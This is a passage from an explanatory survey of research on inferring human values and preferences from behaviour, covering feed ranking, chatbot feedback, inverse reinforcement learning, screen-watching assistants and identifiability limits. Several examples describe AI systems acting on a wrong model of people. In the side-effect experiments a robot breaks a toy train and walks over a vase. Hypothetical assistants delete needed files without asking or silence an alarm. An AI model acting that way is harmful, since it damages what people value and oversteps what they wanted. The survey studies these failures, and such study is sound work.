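One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person wanted most out of the roughly 20 they had rated. The resulting lists were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between these lists and Twitter's in how readers felt about either side.

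This conflicts with an audit by Agan and colleagues, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan use as evidence. The audit found that Facebook's feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race or religion, although users said they valued those posts equally. Ranking by stated preference would have reduced the bias on Facebook, whereas on Twitter it might increase people's exposure to their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately. If they do, a platform that correctly inferred their considered preferences would still give them a one-sided feed, and anyone who objected to it would need a reason other than the users' own wishes.

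The simulation chose from only 20 tweets, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so few of them may have been civil tweets from political opponents. Using hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets greatly reduced hostile content without making the list more one-sided. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Twitter's ranking also influenced the comparison list, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

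### Learning from what people say to chatbots

Chatbot users can say what was wrong with a reply, which feed users seldom do. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such comments in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, using a language model to sort users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% tried again with some feedback, such as asking for more detail, and 5% repeated the request without adding anything. Only 1% expressed satisfaction, so a method that learned only from praise would have had few examples.

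The first method uses the user's next message as feedback. The model rewrites its unsatisfactory reply in response to that message, and training makes the rewrite more probable than the original. The second method is for requests that received no feedback. A language model summarises the user's preferences from her past conversations, a reward model scores 64 possible replies using this summary, and training favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one.

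Both methods improved a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at following instructions and adapting to individual users, and a study with human judges supported this result. With the second method, the model won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction-following, after a correction for length. The first method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but it relied on simulated users who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong.

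Some of the feedback was also about replies that the model had not written. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues replaced its replies with new ones from Llama, which was given the surrounding conversation. A user's complaint that an answer was too short might then follow an answer that was long enough. Jin and colleagues discarded new replies that scored lower than the originals, which would remove some of these mismatches.

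Shopping assistants have a second signal, because the log records whether the customer bought anything. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained an assistant on logs from the Chinese retailer JD.COM. The first stage of training rewards the assistant for ranking the product the customer bought near the top of its list. The reward is 1 point if that product is ranked first, 0.63 if it is second and 0.29 if it is tenth. The assistant gets nothing for ranking any other product highly, even one the customer would have liked better but never saw.

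In the second stage, a language model checks the customer's next message for criticism, an unmet requirement, a plain rejection or a comparison between products. A copy of the assistant that can read this message then acts as a teacher, and the assistant learns to match the teacher's word probabilities without seeing the message. In tests on real logs, the trained assistant gave better recommendations and more helpful replies than the comparison methods, and it agreed better with measures of customer satisfaction. The method leaves out messages in which customers change the subject or abandon the task, because these give little information about what was wrong. Customers too dissatisfied to explain themselves therefore have less influence on what the assistant learns.

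### Different people ask different questions

Developers often use the softmax formula to fit a reward function to people's choices between two chatbot replies. The choice set is known because the person saw both replies, but she usually wrote the question too. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out that her reasons for asking are a confounder, because they can affect both what she asks and which reply she prefers. For example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other people and are more likely to want technical answers.

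Suppose 90% of the people who ask a chatbot about drug interactions are doctors. Doctors prefer the technical reply 80% of the time and patients 20% of the time, so users in the log prefer it 74% of the time. A hospital then offers the chatbot to patients, who now ask 90% of these questions. The true figure falls to 26%, but a reward function learned from the log with only the text as input still scores the technical reply higher.

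Recording each person's aim helps only if people with different aims sometimes ask the same kinds of question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a public dataset in two parts. In one part, people asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the less harmful one. Other researchers had added artificial labels showing which reply each aim would favour in the other part, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often a person's aim matched the type of question, from half the time, where the two are unrelated, to always.

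They trained three reward models, each given the person's aim. The simplest took the aim and the text together as input. The second summarised the text without using the aim, then scored the summary separately for each aim. The third did the same, but with an added penalty for summaries that revealed the aim, much as counterfactual IRL hides the doctor's choice of treatment.

When aim and question type always matched in training, all three models were right less than 55% of the time on unmatched pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They did well on new matched pairs, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. All three improved as unmatched pairs became more common in training. The model with the penalty did best, especially when unmatched pairs were rare.

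Coverage can also be poor when everyone has the same aim. In another experiment, the true reward depended on how truthful a reply was and how well it followed instructions. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, the model was right on 64.5% of test pairs in which one reply was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs fell to 59.7% with a training correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, and to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. Accuracy on pairs like those in training stayed between 67% and 70%.

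Ordinary logs do not record the person's aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices or inferring their aims from past conversations, the way Jin and colleagues infer preferences. They would prefer that developers assign questions at random, which breaks the link between aim and question. Jin and colleagues object to such data because annotators judge replies to questions they had no reason to ask. A patient who rates answers about drug interactions as a paid task may choose differently from one who has just been prescribed a second drug. Developers could instead randomise the replies to users' own questions. This would improve coverage of the replies, but users' reasons for asking would remain a confounder.

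## Human values from records of ordinary life

Stuart Russell, who helped introduce IRL, has proposed using it on a large scale to teach AI systems what people value. Steinhardt and Evans name him as the proposal's most notable advocate in their essay on wrong models of human behaviour. They point out that any record of what people do could serve as data. Web logs, videos, history books and novels all contain evidence about what people want, and nobody has to label it.

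In Russell's version, the machine also stays uncertain about what people want, like the robot in the paperclip game that Russell helped to design. Suppose an assistant could delete a woman's old files. It estimates an 80% chance that she would be glad, a gain of 1 point, and a 20% chance that it would destroy something she needs, a loss of 10 points. Deleting the files has an expected value of −1.2. Asking her first has an expected value of 0.7, after subtracting 0.1 for the interruption. An assistant that rounded 80% up to certainty would delete the files without asking.

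Accurate probabilities matter most in situations that the records cover poorly. Steinhardt and Evans expect systems that learn values from these records to eventually act with much broader scope than any living person, so they will often face situations that no log contains. A machine with accurate probabilities would be unsure in those situations, and would ask or hold back. Most objections to the proposal are reasons to expect the probabilities to be wrong.

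### Evidence from an unbroken vase

Some of the evidence, like the untrodden carpet that Jeon and colleagues describe, does not require a record of actions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. People easily forget to state such preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase, which suggests that she wants it intact.

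Suppose a person who does not care about a vase has a 10% chance of breaking it each time she walks across the room. After 20 walks, there is a 12% chance that it is still intact. If she does care, it is almost certain to be intact. A robot that starts with even odds and sees the intact vase therefore becomes 89% sure that she cares. If the vase stands where nobody walks, it would be intact either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

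The algorithm does this calculation for every reward function it considers. It assumes that Alice makes softmax choices, imagines all the ways she could have acted since some earlier time, and adds up the probabilities of those that end in the present state $s_0$:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{histories ending in }s_0}p(\text{history}\mid\theta).$$

Shah and colleagues' method picks the reward weights $\theta$ that make the present state most probable, allowing for a prior, and adds the resulting reward to the one in the robot's instructions. They compared this with following the instructions alone and with two more cautious approaches, one that penalises any change to the room and one that penalises actions that make some states unreachable.

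| Task | Instructions alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

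The robot that was penalized for change immediately broke the toy train to stop it moving. General caution about side effects is also wrong for the battery, because Alice would welcome its replacement. In the apple task, the robot had no instructions, but two apples in a basket suggested that Alice wanted more.

The last row shows a failure of coverage. Alice had no reason to go near the distant vase, so the robot could learn nothing about her wishes from the vase's condition, and it walked over the vase. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because it also considered walks that would have taken her past it.

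Inferences about what to avoid were also more robust than inferences about what to do. If the robot overestimates how long Alice has been in the room, the intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she cares about it. But if the robot thinks she took 100 steps to pick two apples, it will infer that she hardly wants apples, since she could have picked many more.

These experiments all used small grid worlds with known transition dynamics and hand-chosen features. Shah and colleagues add that some preferences leave no such trace. For example, people want the air to contain oxygen, but they did nothing to put it there, so the method would not infer that they want it.

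### Assistants that watch the screen

The systems closest to Russell's proposal observe what people do on their own devices. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses language models to turn emails or screenshots into plain statements about the user, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. A wedding invitation on the screen might lead to the statements that the user is going to a friend's wedding, with a score of 10, and that he needs to rent a suit, with a score of 4. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related older statements and revises them.

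Eighteen people each ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged ten of its statements. They rated 76% correct, including every statement with the highest confidence. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 0.17 (0 is perfect). A version that could not look up older statements was right nearly as often, at 73%, but had a Brier score of 0.36.

Five people then let a version of the system watch their screens for five days. They rated 79% of the sampled statements correct, but the Brier score was 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues describe the system as well calibrated in both studies and attribute most of the error to underconfidence, which they consider safer than overconfidence. The scores are less impressive than this suggests, because a fixed confidence of 76% for every email statement would have scored about 0.18, and a fixed confidence of 50% in the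 screen study would have scored 0.25, better than the system's 0.28.

In the screen study, an assistant called Gumbo used the statements to make suggestions and carry some of them out. Participants gave 25% of the suggestions a 6 or 7 out of 7. They rated another 21% as on the right track but badly executed. Two of the five participants wanted to keep the assistant. All five knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance, so they may have judged it more generously than strangers would.

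Some errors came from the log itself. One person's inbox contained a phishing email, and the system mistook its subject for one of the person's interests. Another participant said the emails in the account did not represent their life.

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) take on the narrower task of predicting what a person will do next. They used 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 people, covering about 1,800 hours of use over four weeks in 2021. A vision-language model turned these into 360,000 short descriptions of actions. For each person, they trained a model on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. The model, LongNAP, reads the last 16 actions, looks up notes it made about similar moments, and predicts the next eight actions, which cover about two minutes.

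A language model scored the predictions from 0 to 1 by their similarity to what the person did. LongNAP averaged 0.38, behaviour cloning averaged 0.21, and the best comparison method, a larger commercial model given examples from the person's past, averaged 0.27. About 17% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, which means they got the main activity right but missed some details. Among its most confident predictions, 26% scored that high. When Shaikh and colleagues trained LongNAP on ten people and tested it on five others, its lead over the best comparison method fell from 39% to 13%.

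### Predicting an action and wanting it done

The two systems are built for different purposes. Shaikh and colleagues illustrate the prediction task with someone who snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. A good predictor forecasts another snooze. They also released a simple assistant, SleepWalk, that carries out the predicted actions for the user. It could therefore accurately predict a snooze and silence the alarm of someone who needs to get up. They warn that habitual procrastinators may not want a model that helps them procrastinate.

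An assistant can also go wrong by doing a task the person would have enjoyed. One of Gumbo's users liked planning trips and had a honeymoon coming up. A predictor could correctly forecast that this person would plan the trip, but an assistant that acted on the forecast by planning it for them would take away that pleasure. Gumbo had recorded the preference, so it suggested a few changes and left the planning to the user.

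The difference grows in situations the person has never been in. Suppose a woman gets her first letter from a tax inspector, and an assistant predicts from her record that she would leave it unopened for a month. The prediction may be accurate, but it would be a bad plan for the assistant to follow. She would want the assistant to act on what she cares about, such as staying out of trouble, but her record has no examples of how she would do that when dealing with a tax inspector.

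*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to infer goals, which is closer to what such an assistant needs. The model takes a person's observed actions and lists several possible goals, each with a probability. Training rewards it for goals that are plausible beforehand and make the observed actions likely, with a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. If two goals are equally plausible beforehand and one makes the actions three times as likely, the reward is highest when the model gives that goal 75% and the other 25%. When someone setting a table picks up a second plate, the probability of a dinner for two or more rises, and the assistant can fetch cutlery.

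Small models trained this way outperformed the comparison methods in simulated grids and households, and helped real people in a further study. Considering several possible goals is in the spirit of Russell's proposal. But training still depends on how well a goal explains a person's behaviour, and a goal the person doesn't have may explain it very well.

### When a wrong model predicts better

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal but is wrong about two of her days scores 98%, so a method that selects for accuracy would choose the first. If a shortcut to the goal opens up, the first model wrongly predicts that she will carry on with the boring work, and an assistant that relied on it might even find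 more boring work for her.

They describe three things an analyst can get wrong about a person:

- **Her actions.** A video shows a pilot hitting back at an attacker. If the blow was a reflex, it may say nothing about what the pilot values, but software that labels it as an action will treat it as a choice. An analyst may also assume that someone could have done something she could not, as with the shopper who never noticed the cheaper packet.
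- **Her information.** Someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted a walk.
- **Her long-term plans.** A web log may show a student reading course notes every day but not the exam or the job that followed. Many logs also contain only brief glimpses of many different people, so an analyst cannot tell whether two people want different things or have reached different stages of the same plan.

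Knowing all three is not enough if the analyst misunderstands how the person decides. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last day. Suppose having the paper written is worth 2.5 points to her, the work of writing it is worth $-1$ point, and the benefit comes a day after the work. Alice is a hyperbolic discounter, so she divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1+d$. Writing today is worth $-1+2.5/2=0.25$ to her, while planning to write tomorrow is worth $-1/2+2.5/3=0.33$. So she waits, and the next day she makes the same calculation. On the last day, her only alternative is never to write the paper, which is worth 0, so she writes it.

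An observer who assumes that Alice's choices are optimal apart from noise concludes from her waiting that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, such an observer was very confident of this after six days. When Alice did the work on the ninth day, the estimate returned to about its starting point, because the observer now attributed everything she had done to noise. An observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that Alice did not care.

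Allowing for the right bias therefore solves Alice's case, but the analyst has to know which bias that is. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes learning people's biases from data instead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe this method as starting from a flexible model of a softmax chooser and adapting it to fit a person who makes systematic mistakes.

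The method has to assume either that people choose roughly by softmax or that the analyst already knows what they want in some tasks. The second assumption may be reasonable for games. If a woman plays chess to win, the analyst could learn how she plans from her bad moves and use this to interpret her emails. But she may not make the same kinds of mistake in email as in chess.

### With every action on record

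Better data would remove some of these difficulties. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano asks what would still be difficult for a machine with unlimited computing power and complete data about human behaviour. If the data included what a person would do in any situation, there would be no covariate shift, and the machine could predict her actions without error. But to find a policy better than hers, it would still need to know which of her actions were mistakes.

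Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the record cannot settle this. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the person's wants into actions. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if he could have a treatment that always worked. All of these explanations fit everything he does:

| How Bob turns wants into actions | What Bob wants |
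|---|---|
| He always picks the best action | To smoke |
| He gives in to cravings | To stop smoking |
| He always picks the worst action | The opposite of all he does |
| He acts the same way whatever he wants | Nothing |

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The different reward functions that fitted Zurcher's record all did so on the assumption that he chose well, and observing him under other transition dynamics could have told them apart. Observing Bob in new environments does not help, because the wrong explanations also predict what he does there. Whatever policy the machine follows, under some reward function that fits the record it would lose at least half of what the worst possible policy could lose.

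Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose the shortest program for Bob's behaviour has 10,000 bits. Applying the planner to the reward in any explanation reproduces his behaviour and takes only a few more bits, so no explanation can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. The last explanation in the table is his behaviour plus an empty reward, which takes perhaps 10,020 bits. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how serious they are. If this brings its length to 10,500 bits, a rule that halves the probability for each extra bit gives it almost no chance of being chosen.

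Armstrong and Mindermann prove only part of this argument, that the empty explanations are among the shortest given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that a sensible explanation is much longer, because human biases are untidy. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include that difference. But even if the sensible explanation were short, its reverse would be about as short, because changing "best" to "worst" and reversing the sign of the reward adds very little to the program.

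This also weakens the protection that uncertainty was supposed to give. If a machine assigns equal probability to a reward function and its opposite, every action has an expected value of zero, including asking the person a question. The answer would not help either, because someone who always picks the worst action would also give the worst answer.

### Assumptions that may be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the task can be done. People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a reasonable way to pursue it.

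The fairly weak assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want rules out the last two explanations of Bob. Deciding between the first two requires an assumption about which choices should count for more. Steinhardt and Evans report a proposal to give more weight to decisions that people have thought about at length, discussed with experts or tried out first. If Bob smokes whenever he is tired but, after a week's thought, signs up for a course to help him quit, this assumption favours the view that he wants to quit. *MindZero* also makes an assumption of this kind by starting with a low probability for goals that go against common sense, such as putting food in the dishwasher.

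In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how far behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given size. This error ranges from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies alike, to 1, for a reward function and its reverse. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

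For example, if the commuter takes the toll bridge on 51 mornings in 100 and the free road on the rest, softmax with $\mu=1$ implies that she prefers the bridge by 0.04. If a habit that the model leaves out lowers the figure to 49, the model implies that she prefers the free road by 0.04. This reversal is the largest possible error on this scale, although she would lose very little by following the wrong advice.

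Other small errors do more harm. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose 1 point now or a larger reward ten steps later. If her discount factor is 0.9, the later reward is worth 2.87 points to her, but an analyst who assumes 0.95 will estimate its worth at 1.67. If an assistant using that estimate has to choose for her between this reward and one worth 2 points, with both available at once, it will wrongly pick the 2-point reward, even though it may have predicted all her earlier choices correctly.

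Skalse and Abate's first paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), classified an inferred reward only as equivalent to the true one or not, so it treated small and large errors alike. Their later work, including *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is meant to show how accurate a model of behaviour must be before researchers can trust the reward inferred from it. It gives conditions that cover every kind of error, but checking them for a real person would require knowing how that person turns wants into actions.

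Some evidence suggests that a rough model can be good enough. Giles and Chan simulated people who were still learning and found that an observer usually did well by assuming that people learn, even with the wrong settings for how they do it. They also confirmed the point of their two-button example in an environment with four possible reward functions, where 500 rollouts from a learner whose choices were not too noisy made the observer almost certain of the right one. This depends on people repeating what turned out well for them, which is a weaker assumption than that they always choose well. The evidence comes only from simulations in which the observer knew the possible rewards in advance.

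Mistakes can also reveal what a person prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole, whichever reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so an observer who knows she is an optimist learns her preference. An observer who believes she is rational might conclude instead that she doesn't mind falling in.

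### Asking the person

An assistant can also ask questions to learn about situations missing from the log, such as the letter from the tax inspector, and to correct a wrong model before it does harm. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot should tell Alice when its instructions conflict with what it has inferred from the room. Similarly, one of the five people in the screen study would have preferred Gumbo to check low-confidence guesses, such as how well the participant knew PowerPoint.

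Answers need interpretation as well. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values depend on the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. An assistant therefore has to assume that answers are mostly honest and considered. This assumption is normative, though few people would object to it.

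The assistant also has to know when to ask. In the example of the old files, the assistant loses 10 points for a mistake and 0.1 for a question, so it should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. If it lost only half a point for a mistake, the threshold would be 80%. The assistant will interrupt people needlessly if it is underconfident and delete files they need if it is overconfident. Its confidence scores therefore have to be accurate in the situations where it acts, including those missing from the log.
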